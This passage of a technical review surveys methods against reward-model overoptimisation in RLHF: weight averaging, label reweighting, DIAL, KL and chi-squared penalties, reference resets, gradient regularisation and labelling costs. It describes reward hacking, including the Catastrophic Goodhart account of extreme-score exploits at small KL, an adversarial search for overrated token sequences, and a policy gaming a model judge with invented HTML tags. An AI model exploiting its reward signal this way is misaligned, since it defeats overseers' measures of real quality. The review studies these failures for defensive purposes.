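- averaging the parameters gives it a weight proportional to p²

The square appears because the average shrinks the feature twice, once in each layer. A useful feature that 90% of the runs learn keeps a weight of 0.81, while a quirk that helps one run in ten to memorise a wrong label falls to 0.01. The useful feature counts 81 times as much as the quirk, compared with nine times in an ensemble. The exponent would be larger in a deeper network. The analysis assumes that features don't overlap and that every run either learns a feature fully or misses it, so it plausibly explains why averaging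 helps but doesn't predict by how much.

Under the same formula, however, a bias that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight. If all the runs learn to prefer longer summaries and only half learn to check whether the summary is accurate, length outweighs accuracy by two to one in an ensemble and by four to one in the averaged model. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for length shared by all the runs would probably survive averaging, but under their formula its influence could also grow.

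### Results with machine-made labels

Ramé and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. PaLM-L, a large Google language model prompted to imitate human judgement, provided the labels and also judged which policy's summaries were better. A separate reward model, larger than those being averaged, gave each summary a control score.

In the best-known result, a policy trained for 3,500 steps against an average of six reward models had a 79.4% win rate over one trained for 3,000 steps against the best single model. The first policy also beat the supervised model 99.8% of the time. Human judges of summaries often disagree, so such a lopsided result may partly reflect preferences of PaLM-L that people don't share.

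Overoptimisation still occurred with every reward model, as the control score rose and then collapsed, but the collapse came later when more models were averaged. Averaging ten models delayed it longer than averaging six but did not raise the peak. With 25% of the labels swapped, averaged models again did better than single ones. The averaged model stayed reliable for longer, so it worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single model did.

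The evidence comparing weight averaging with ensembles is more limited, because the researchers tested only ensembles of two models to save computing. Averaging the weights of the same two models gave a clearly higher control score in reinforcement learning, which is the fairest evidence that averaging parameters can beat averaging scores. This result doesn't show how an average of six models would compare with an ensemble of six.

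The researchers also used extra labels to choose which reward models to average. They trained ten and ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 comparisons of summaries from other policies, including some already trained with reinforcement learning. The six-model average used the top six. Adding the best models first gave higher accuracy than adding them in random order. A developer without labels on comparable answers would have to choose models another way, and might gain less.

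### Losing the warning that models disagree

An averaged model gives each answer only one score, so the developer can't use disagreement between models to penalize uncertainty during training or to choose which answers people should label. Ramé and colleagues reply that the plain mean often does about as well as rules that use uncertainty. This fits what Eisenstein and colleagues found, but not the noisy-label results of Coste and colleagues. A developer could still measure some disagreement by keeping the original copies and running them on a small sample of the policy's answers.

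Weight averaging also cannot combine models with different pretraining, which was the most useful kind of variety in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles. It does not always work even for models that share their pretraining, as Wolf and colleagues found with reward models from different rounds.

### Counting old labels by what the policy writes now

Weight averaging leaves the label data as it is. Reweighting tries to correct the mismatch between that data and the policy. Ackermann and colleagues aim for θ*, the best compromise for the current policy's answers, without collecting any new labels. They multiply each label's contribution to the training loss by

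w = [π(A) × π(B)] / [π₀(A) × π₀(B)]

where A and B are the two answers in the pair, π is their probability under the current policy and π₀ their probability under the policy that wrote them. A pair that the current policy would write twice as often counts twice as much. The labeller's choice doesn't appear in the formula, because a person's preference between two given answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. With unlimited labels, the weighted fit reaches the same loss as θ*.

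After the policy has trained on 100,000 answers, the researchers compute the labels' weights and retrain the reward model. They then make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the reward model should now be accurate near this policy. They also reset the value function, a network that predicts the reward and helps steady training. Each round of these steps counts as one correction. Two corrections lengthened training of a 1-billion-parameter policy from 549 to 653 minutes.

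In a small two-dimensional demonstration, ordinary training stalled, but two corrections with exactly these weights brought the policy close to the optimum. Doing the same for language models is much harder because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound.

By a standard rule of thumb, the effective number of labels after reweighting is at most the actual number divided by e^(2 × KL), with the factor of 2 because each label involves two answers. The researchers had about 278,000 labelled pairs. If the policy's KL from its starting point were only 5 nats, these would be equivalent to at most about 13 equally weighted pairs. Their policies moved tens of nats, at which point a single pair could outweigh all the others.

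### How much correction is left after flattening

To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raise every weight to a small power, η. At η = 1 the weights are exact, and at η = 0 they are all equal. In the main experiments they set η = 0.001, which is almost zero:

| Change in the probability of each answer | Exact weight of the pair | Weight at η = 0.001 | Weight at η = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
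| A million times higher | 10¹² | 1.03 | 2.29 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A million times lower | 10⁻¹² | 0.97 | 0.44 |

At η = 0.001, the flattened weights of the pairs in the top and bottom rows differ by about 6%, although their exact weights differ by a factor of 10²⁴. A pair's probability would have to fall by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰ to halve its flattened weight. The researchers also used a second adjustment that caps the exact weight at 10 before flattening, so no pair could have a final weight above about 1.002.

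Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this value of η roughly averages the probability ratio over tokens. For two answers of 106 tokens each, the length in their chatbot experiments, a true average would need an η of about 0.005, so they flattened the weights about five times more. They acknowledge that flattening brings back some bias. With this much flattening, the guarantee that the weighted fit approaches θ* no longer applies, and the retrained reward model has learned from almost the same data as the original.

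Weaker flattening can show whether the correction itself matters. With one correction, the policy's win rate was 74.3% or 74.4% at η = 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03. All of these beat the 64.4% from ordinary training, but a thirtyfold increase in η brought no further gain. If the weights caused most of the improvement, one would expect the win rate to vary more regularly with their strength.

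### Results, and where the gain came from

The main experiments followed the gold and proxy method. An 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled every pair and judged the trained policies' answers against reference answers. These are the win rates:

| Policy | Task | Ordinary training | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | Summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
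| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | Summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Chatbot answers | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Chatbot answers | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, and each of the other rows reports a single run. The gains are large for summaries but only three or four points for chatbot answers. In another test, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, and two corrections raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%. No human evaluators judged any of these policies.

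Further corrections brought smaller gains. In a single run with the 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 71.7% with two corrections to 74.4% with three and 74.9% with four.

The full procedure is clearly better than ordinary training here, but that doesn't settle whether reweighting is the reason. Ackermann and colleagues changed parts of the procedure separately, again in single runs with the 1-billion-parameter model on summaries:

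| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| Value function reset, nothing else changed | 60.0% |
| KL reference moved, nothing else changed | 67.5% |
| Full method, one correction | 68.6% |
| Full method, two corrections | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. Reweighting could have added at most the remaining 4.2 points in this test, and a single run can easily be off by a few points.

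Moving the reference also lets the policy travel further for the same penalty, so weakening an ordinary KL penalty might achieve the same result. The researchers tried a range of strengths. Some gave better policies than their default of β = 0.05, but none reached the gold score of the full method, even though they had not tuned β for that method. A weaker penalty alone therefore doesn't explain the full method's result. However, every run in the sweep kept the original reference policy, so the sweep doesn't show how much reweighting adds once the reference moves.

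The most informative control would retrain the reward model at the same points with all the weights equal and change nothing else. Retraining can help even without reweighting, because the new reward model may make slightly different mistakes from the old one, so a policy that has learned to exploit the old one loses some of its advantage. Ackermann and colleagues did not include this control. With η = 0.001, their method is close to this control, which makes it hard to credit the reweighting with much of the gain.

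Reweighting also requires the developer to know how likely the original policy was to write each answer. This is easy if one known model wrote all the answers, but many label collections mix answers from several models or from people.

### Learning from the policy's new answers without people

The policy's new answers are free to generate, although human judgements of them cost money. Two other methods use these answers directly instead of reweighting old ones.

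Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, use a program to label the trained policy's answers. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt, and a smaller language model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, the program picks the highest-scoring answer in that group as the winner and a random answer from outside it as the loser. The researchers retrain the reward model on the human and machine-made labels together, then train a new policy, starting from the supervised model.

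These labels were only slightly better than guesses, matching the simulated annotators' choices 59% of the time, compared with 56% when the old reward model chose between two answers. The method also leans towards prompts with a standard answer. It tended to reject open-ended requests, such as a short biography of a famous scientist, because the policy's answers were too varied to form a large group. The winning answers averaged 510 characters and the losing ones 449, so the machine-made labels could strengthen an existing preference for length.

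For a 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated judges, and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human labels and human judges. The second gain could well be chance on a test of 805 prompts, and Lang and colleagues took the 55.1% from an earlier project instead of collecting new judgements. When Ackermann and colleagues built their own version of the method, it scored 57.1% on summaries, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training, and results varied widely between runs.

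DIAL, which Wu and Choudhury (2025) present in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, uses the new answers without labels. It adds a second head to the reward model, called a critic, which learns to distinguish the old labelled answers from the new unlabelled ones. The main network learns to represent both in ways the critic can't distinguish, while the reward head learns from the old labels. If the network represents the two kinds of answer similarly, what the reward head has learned about the old ones may carry over to the new ones.

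Wu and Choudhury applied DIAL during reinforcement learning, adapting the reward model to the policy's latest answers after each pass through the prompts. The policy had to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous and refuse harmful ones, so they could check its answers without a gold model. Over three runs, the policy improved faster with DIAL than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. But the task has only two kinds of correct behaviour, and a reward model for open-ended writing has to assess far more.

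DIAL can also match old and new answers incorrectly. In an example from the paper, a reward model learns to pick the vegetable out of a group of fruits, and the new task is to pick the fruit out of a group of vegetables. The network could make the two sets look alike by matching the new vegetables with the old fruits, which gives the right choices, or by matching fruits with fruits, which gives the wrong ones. The unlabelled data contains nothing that distinguishes the correct matching from the incorrect one.

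### Kinds of answer that no labeller has seen

None of these methods can supply new human judgements. In another experiment, Wu and Choudhury trained reward models on scored fragments of student essays and tested them on whole essays. The correlation with human scores was 0.52 with ordinary training and 0.58 with DIAL, compared with 0.86 for a reward model trained on scored whole essays. DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap, although its training included thousands of whole essays without their scores. Fragments and whole essays differ more than the answers from successive versions of a policy usually do, but a heavily trained policy can also end up writing answers quite unlike those in the label data.

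Reweighting has a similar limit, because it can't make up for missing pairs. A realistic number of old labels leaves out many kinds of new answer. In theory, enough old labels would eventually include every kind, since a language model gives every possible answer some probability.

In the earlier example, people like 200-word answers best. Suppose their liking falls with the square of the distance from 200 words. The old labels cover answers of 50 to 150 words, and the policy now writes 300. Strong reweighting would concentrate on pairs close to 150 words, where a straight-line reward model would have a slope about half as steep as one fitted to all the labels. This helps because a KL penalty can more easily hold the policy back when the reward for extra length is smaller. But the slope would still be positive, when at 300 words it should be negative, and averaging several such reward models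 would also give a positive slope. Correcting the sign requires labels on answers longer than 200 words.

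## KL penalties and other limits on how far the policy moves

A developer with one reward model and no new labels can still limit the damage from the reward model's errors by keeping the policy's answers close to those that people judged. The usual method is a KL penalty, which works even if nobody knows where the reward model is wrong. But it limits good changes as well as bad ones, and several recent papers argue that it also fails to prevent some of the bad ones.

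### How the penalty changes each answer's probability

Training with a KL penalty aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

The training program estimates the penalty from the answers the policy generates. It subtracts β × log(π/π_ref) from each answer's reward, where π and π_ref are the answer's probabilities under the current policy and the reference policy. Some developers keep β fixed, while others, including Ziegler and colleagues, adjust it during training to hold the KL divergence near a target.

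At the best possible policy, reward − β × log(π/π_ref) has the same value for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would improve the objective. Rearranging gives the solution that appeared earlier in the theory of ensembles: π is proportional to

π_ref × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The flawed one has a reference probability of 0.01 and an inflated reward model score of 5. The sound one has a reference probability of 0.99 and a score of 2.

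| β | Flawed answer | Sound answer | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 97.3% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 16.9% | 83.1% | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 4.56 |

The change is abrupt. The two answers are equally likely at a β of about 0.65, and by 0.3 the sound answer has nearly disappeared. The formula is the same whether or not the scores are right, so if the first answer really were better, a β of 3 would still hold it to 2.7%. The penalty limits both the harm from a wrong score and the benefit from a correct one, and it can't be used to tell which is happening.

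A few answers have such extreme probability ratios that the estimated penalty becomes very noisy, so developers often clip the logarithm of the ratio to between −τ and τ. Tang and colleagues show that a lower τ reduces the noise but also changes the objective, which sampling more answers doesn't correct. With τ = 10, an answer that has become a billion times as likely receives the same penalty as one that has become 22,000 times as likely.

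### Gao and colleagues' comparison with early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested penalties of several strengths with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, policies trained with and without a penalty had about the same gold score. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much like stopping an unpenalised run early.

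The penalised policies reached higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones at a given KL divergence, but their gold scores were no higher, so the gap between the two scores was wider. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

If this result holds generally, a penalty can't raise the peak of the true reward curve. It can only help the policy stop near the peak, and a developer who doesn't know where the peak is will find choosing β as hard as choosing when to stop training. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Some later experiments, described below, found that a penalty improves on early stopping.

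Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also has a built-in limit on how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit slowed the growth of KL divergence from the initial policy. It also seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, though the researchers didn't know why.

They also point out that KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much a policy's behaviour has changed. Changes unrelated to the reward can increase KL divergence a lot, and a very small but well-aimed change can alter the policy's behaviour substantially.

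### When a small KL divergence allows an enormous score

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, take the idea of a small, well-aimed change to its limit. They prove that, under certain conditions, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score at almost no KL divergence, with no gain in true quality. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result has four premises:

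1. The reward model's score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an error.
2. Under the reference policy, the errors make the score heavy-tailed, meaning that very high scores become rare more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(sx) × P(score > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s, however small.
3. True quality is light-tailed, so exceptionally good answers do become rare at least exponentially fast.
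4. Each step of writing simply adds a token to the text, and the score depends only on the finished text. This is an accurate description of ordinary RLHF.

Then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. As the limit approaches zero, the policy's true quality approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent of true quality.

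Suppose we pick a very high score t and change the policy so that answers scoring above t appear a fraction c/t of the time, leaving it otherwise unchanged. The average score then rises by roughly c or more. The next table shows the resulting KL divergence for c = 10 under two invented score distributions. The reference policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−t) in the light-tailed one.

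| Score threshold t | Share of answers above t after the change | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, exploitation takes less KL divergence as the scores get more extreme. In the last row, the policy writes the same answers as before 99.9% of the time, yet its average score rises by at least 10. With β = 1, the KL penalty is 0.01. With the light tail, the same gain takes about 10 nats at every threshold shown.

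The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow without limit, in which case true quality might grow too. They are more worried about methods that cap the KL divergence or hold it near a target. Once the score is very high, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme. To stay within the cap, the policy has to reduce its KL divergence elsewhere, and giving up quality on ordinary answers lowers the score less than exploiting less often would. A bounded reward would prevent the problem.

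Their result for light tails is reassuring. If the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They find the same division between heavy and light tails when a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n sampling.

The reassuring result doesn't apply to Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the gold score eventually fell. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. For example, if a reward model overrates length, its error depends on a feature of the answer that also affects quality. So light tails rule out one way a KL penalty can fail, but ordinary overoptimisation remains possible.

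### Testing reward models for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores were approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, while Starling's were ambiguous. They then used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. This test is more relevant because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens. These scores also looked approximately normal.

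Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also used a search method from work on jailbreaks to find token sequences that Starling scored very highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model. The sequence's log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average score. Best-of-n sampling would gain far more from the same KL divergence.

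This is good evidence that the catastrophic case did not apply to these models and this reference policy. It is weaker evidence about current reward models, which are usually much larger and sometimes generate written reasoning before giving a score. The tests also measured scores rather than errors. A light-tailed score could hide a heavy-tailed error if an equally extreme true quality cancelled it out, but Kwa and colleagues don't expect that in practice.

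### Chi-squared penalties

A KL penalty allows these exploits because the logarithm hardly registers very large probability ratios. The chi-squared divergence, χ², uses the ratio itself:

χ² = (average of π/π_ref over the current policy's answers) − 1

An answer that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and as 1,000 in the chi-squared average. Tang and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error also uses the chi-squared divergence, so limiting that divergence limits the bound directly. A policy with a small KL divergence can still have a very large chi-squared divergence.

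With a chi-squared penalty of strength β, the best policy satisfies

π/π_ref = 1 + (reward − average reward under the reference policy) / (2β)

as long as this is positive for every answer. The ratio now grows in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. In the earlier example, lowering β from 1 to 0.3 raises the flawed answer's share from 2.5% to 6%, where with a KL penalty it rose from 17% to over 99%. The two kinds of β are in different units, so the levels themselves aren't comparable. But the chi-squared penalty has no sudden tipping point, and the flawed answer reaches half only when β falls to about 0.03. A truly better answer with the same score would again be held back just as much.

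Chi-squared divergence also limits what a policy can gain from extreme scores. For any policy,

gain in average score ≤ √(χ² × variance of the score under the reference policy)

If the variance is finite, a policy with a tiny χ² divergence can have only a tiny gain. Many heavy-tailed distributions have finite variance, and for those a χ² penalty blocks the exploit that a KL penalty allows. If the variance is infinite, the inequality does not limit the gain.

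*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies the same idea to training on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It proves that a method with a chi-squared term is robust to the overoptimisation that can arise when a policy learns from another policy's answers.

The experimental support is thinner. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) trained policies with five random seeds for each penalty, using the best strength found for that penalty, and had GPT-4o mini compare their answers with the supervised model's. The median win rate was 52.8% with the chi-squared penalty and 51.5% with the KL penalty. The ranges differed more, from 52.0% to 54.0% with chi-squared and from 11.9% to 53.8% with KL, where only one of the five runs had exploited the reward model badly. A penalty that prevents occasional failures this severe would be valuable even if it didn't improve the median, but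 one bad run in five doesn't establish how often KL penalties fail.

### Resetting the reference policy

A fixed reference policy pulls the policy back towards its starting point, even after long stretches of useful training. Some developers therefore replace the reference with the current policy at intervals, which they call a reference reset. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) examines why this helps. Three of its four authors also worked on the reweighting method described earlier, where moving the reference accounted for much of the gain.

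In theory, resets should do nothing that a weaker penalty can't. If each stage of training reaches its best policy, the first stage multiplies every answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β), and the second stage multiplies the result by e^(reward/β) again. After k stages, the policy is proportional to

original π_ref × e^(k × reward/β)

which is the solution for a single stage with a penalty of β/k. In the two-answer example, three stages at β = 3 would raise the flawed answer to 17%, and ten stages would raise it to over 99%.

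The experiments came out differently. The researchers trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label about 278,000 pairs and to judge the results. They normally reset the reference every 200 steps. These are win rates against reference summaries:

| Policy | Supervised model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
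| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, the researchers also compared a run that used resets and β = 0.3 to one that kept a single reference and used β = 0.06. By the formula, the two should match after five stages. Their proxy scores were similar by about that point, but the gold score was much higher with resets. No fixed β they tried did as well. Neither did a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered β to β/k in stage k, though it improved on a constant β.

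Two policies can have almost the same proxy score but very different true quality, depending on the path training took. The formula leaves this out because it describes only the end point of perfect optimisation.

The researchers explain this by how sharply the score changes around the policy's answers. After each reset, the score climbed quickly and then levelled off. The training gradient shrank only after that, and as it did, the policy settled where small changes to its parameters made little difference to the score. The reward model's loss on the policy's current answers fell over the same period, although nobody had retrained it. Each new stage therefore began in a region where the scores were more reliable. This also fits their finding that longer stages gave better results, though they used more compute.

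### Gradient regularisation

If flat regions are more reliable, developers can aim for them directly. Gradient regularisation replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient:

average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

At each step, the program computes the gradient, shifts the policy's parameters very slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the parameters to shrink the gradient. The method does not limit how far the policy can move from its starting point.

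The theoretical argument assumes that true quality changes gradually from one answer to a similar one. If the reward model gives two nearly identical answers very different scores, at least part of that difference must be an error. Let P be the share of the policy's pairs that are nearly identical but differ in score by more than K, and let m be the most that true quality can differ within such a pair. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues prove that the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

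2 × (σ(K) − σ(m))² × P

where σ is the Bradley-Terry function that turns a score difference into a probability. With K = 2 and m = 0.2, the two probabilities are 88% and 55%. If a tenth of all pairs are of this kind, they add at least 0.02 to the loss.

The proof covers continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, and applies to text only by analogy. It also covers only errors that appear as sharp peaks. If a reward model adds a little to the score for every extra word, the error is a steady slope with no peak, so gradient regularisation may do nothing to stop answers from getting longer. The researchers acknowledge that their method could steer the policy towards a flat region where the scores are wrong, although they didn't see this happen.

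They tested it on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge. They tuned the strength of each method separately and used early stopping in every run:

| Qwen 2.5 policy | Supervised model | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
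| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty beat early stopping alone by between 4 and 9 points, which is evidence against treating the two as equivalent. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty, though by less than two points for the two smaller models. When the researchers repeated the whole process twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty both times. Resets won in the run with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 40.2%.

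A second set of experiments used school maths problems, where an answer key measures true quality. The reward came either from rules that checked the answer and its format, or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model acting as judge. These are the policies' accuracies on test problems:

| Qwen 2.5 policy | Source of reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
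| 0.5 billion | Rules | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion | Rules | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion | Model judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion | Model judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The larger policy started at 37.5% and fell to 1.9% when trained against the judge with no penalty. In one run, the smaller policy exploited the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented the larger policy's collapse. But when the reward was hard to exploit, the penalty held back real improvement, and the smaller policy scored eight points lower than it did without the penalty. Both effects follow from the formula for the penalised solution.

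The maths comparison is less fair to the KL penalty because the researchers reused one value of β from the earlier experiments without tuning it. They didn't tune the strength of gradient regularisation either, but an untuned value may suit one method better than the other. All the policies were also small.

### Hedging across answers

Another method without an explicit KL penalty allows for possible errors in the scores by spreading the policy's probability over several answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes an adversary can change the scores of a prompt's possible answers by a total of δ. The method minimizes the policy's worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's average reward and that of the best policy for the changed scores.

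With a very small δ, the ideal policy always writes the highest-scoring answer. As δ grows, it approaches an even split across all answers. In the two-answer example, it always writes the flawed answer for any δ up to 3, and at δ = 6 it still writes that answer 75% of the time. The ideal policy doesn't depend on the reference probabilities, so it can favor the flawed answer even though the reference model rarely writes it. In actual training, the policy starts from the reference model and changes gradually. The method also adds a bonus to certain high-scoring answers that the policy still seldom writes.

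This method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, a related algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. A standard robust method, which guards against the worst possible reward instead of the worst regret, reached only 0.79. The paper attributes that result to excessive caution, and says that limits on policy movement are also too cautious and suppress useful improvement.

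### Collapse onto a few kinds of answer

A policy can lose most of its variety while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays small. Suppose the reference policy writes ten kinds of answer equally often, and after training 99.9% of the policy's answers are of one kind. The KL divergence is then only 2.3 nats, which is the maximum in this example, because the reference policy already wrote that kind of answer a tenth of the time. The usual formula averages over the answers the trained policy writes, so the kinds it has almost stopped writing have little effect on the result.

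The usual version is called the reverse KL divergence. Swapping the two policies gives the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's answers. In this example, the forward divergence is 5.9 nats if the other nine kinds share the last 0.1% equally, and it grows without limit as their share approaches zero.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARMOR* that this is why KL penalties often fail in long training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model, on maths problems without a KL penalty until its accuracy on a set of competition problems began to fall. They then went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference policy and continued training with penalties of different strengths.

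A KL penalty with β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 delayed the fall in accuracy but didn't prevent it. With β = 1, accuracy stayed stable but didn't improve. Stronger penalties greatly reduced the reverse divergence, while the forward divergence fell much more slowly. Two ways of estimating the KL penalty produced the same pattern.

Their own method uses no KL penalty. For each problem, the policy writes 16 answers, and the researchers add one correct answer from the reference policy, which they call an anchor. They also adjust the training objective as though the answers came from a mixture of the two policies, and in most runs they reset the reference at intervals. These are average scores on three sets of competition problems:

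| Model | Original algorithm | Best checkpoint | After further training with ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | DAPO | 40.6% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | QAE | 43.1% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | DAPO | 45.6% | 54.3% |

The researchers chose checkpoints by their scores on one of the three sets, which somewhat inflates the averages. But with DAPO, both models also improved on the other two sets. Anchors alone prevented the decline, but accuracy peaked lower. With the adjusted objective alone, accuracy first reached a higher peak and then fell as before.

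These experiments are weaker evidence about reward model drift than they seem, because an answer key provided the rewards and there was no reward model to exploit. Accuracy fell because the policy had learned habits that worked on the training problems but not on new ones. The weakness of the KL penalty should carry over to training with a reward model, since it follows from the formula, and Wolf and colleagues also found that heavily trained policies lose variety. The remedy is harder to transfer, because summaries and advice have no answer key like the one Huang and colleagues can use to check that every anchor is correct. Developers could perhaps use labellers' preferred answers as anchors, but the paper doesn't test this.

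### Cautious training before reinforcement learning

Developers sometimes train a policy on a fixed set of labelled pairs first and use reinforcement learning afterwards. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a cautious first stage, which keeps the policy close to its reference, makes the policy more likely to exploit the reward model in the second stage.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO, in which a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference. They used three values of β, then trained each resulting policy on school maths problems against an ensemble of three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each. An answer key gave the true accuracy. The researchers divided the proxy score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the second from the first, and added up the gap over the run, counting only the steps where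 it was positive. They call the total hacking damage:

| β in the first stage | Hacking damage |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

According to the paper, cautious training makes a policy's answers less varied, which leads it into regions where the reward models disagree and are easier to exploit. The paper's own measurements give this little support. Before reinforcement learning, the three policies' outputs were almost equally random. The most cautious policy's answers were also closest to the reward models' training data, although the reward models disagreed slightly more on them. The paper's main proposition is that a higher β makes the output less random, but the proof in its appendix derives the reverse.

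The damage figures are also hard to interpret. For most of each run, the gap was negative because the proxy score had risen less than true accuracy, and the damage measure excludes those steps. For the least cautious policy, the gap fell as low as −3 million, which suggests that the researchers were dividing by a starting value close to zero.

A more basic problem with the design is that the same β controlled the first stage and set the strength of the KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The three runs therefore differed in both stages, and the results can't show which stage mattered. Three results would also fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. A fair test would use the same penalty for all three policies in the second stage and repeat each run several times.

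## What labels, extra reward models and KL penalties cost

A human label costs from about ten cents to $100 or more, while training a small model on that label costs a fraction of a cent. Labels therefore make up most of the cost of a refresh in small projects. Extra reward models and KL penalties need no new labels, but they add computation for every answer the policy generates, which can cost more than the labels in a large training run. Some of these figures come from measured runtimes or costs that projects disclosed, but many are estimates based on other people's prices.

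### Where the figure of $0.67 comes from

A price of $0.67 per human comparison recurs in later cost estimates. It comes from Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, who calculated it from a price list. Google Cloud charged $90 to $129 for classifying 1,000 units of text, each 50 words long, or about $0.11 per unit. A Reddit post and two summaries of it averaged 304 words in total, so the price was

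304 / 50 × $0.11 = $0.67

This estimate of the cost of a comparison assumes that comparing texts takes no more work per word than classifying one. It leaves out the cost of training annotators and paying experts. Sarr (2025), in *The Economics of Alignment*, later called the figure empirical and used it as an upper bound that covers quality control and expert subjects, but the original calculation doesn't support either use.

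### Why prices differ so much

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of open reward models, reports a labelling cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The annotators could use search engines and language models, and some were authors who worked unpaid. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a cost of ¥6.3 (a little under $1) per pair for judgements from three people.

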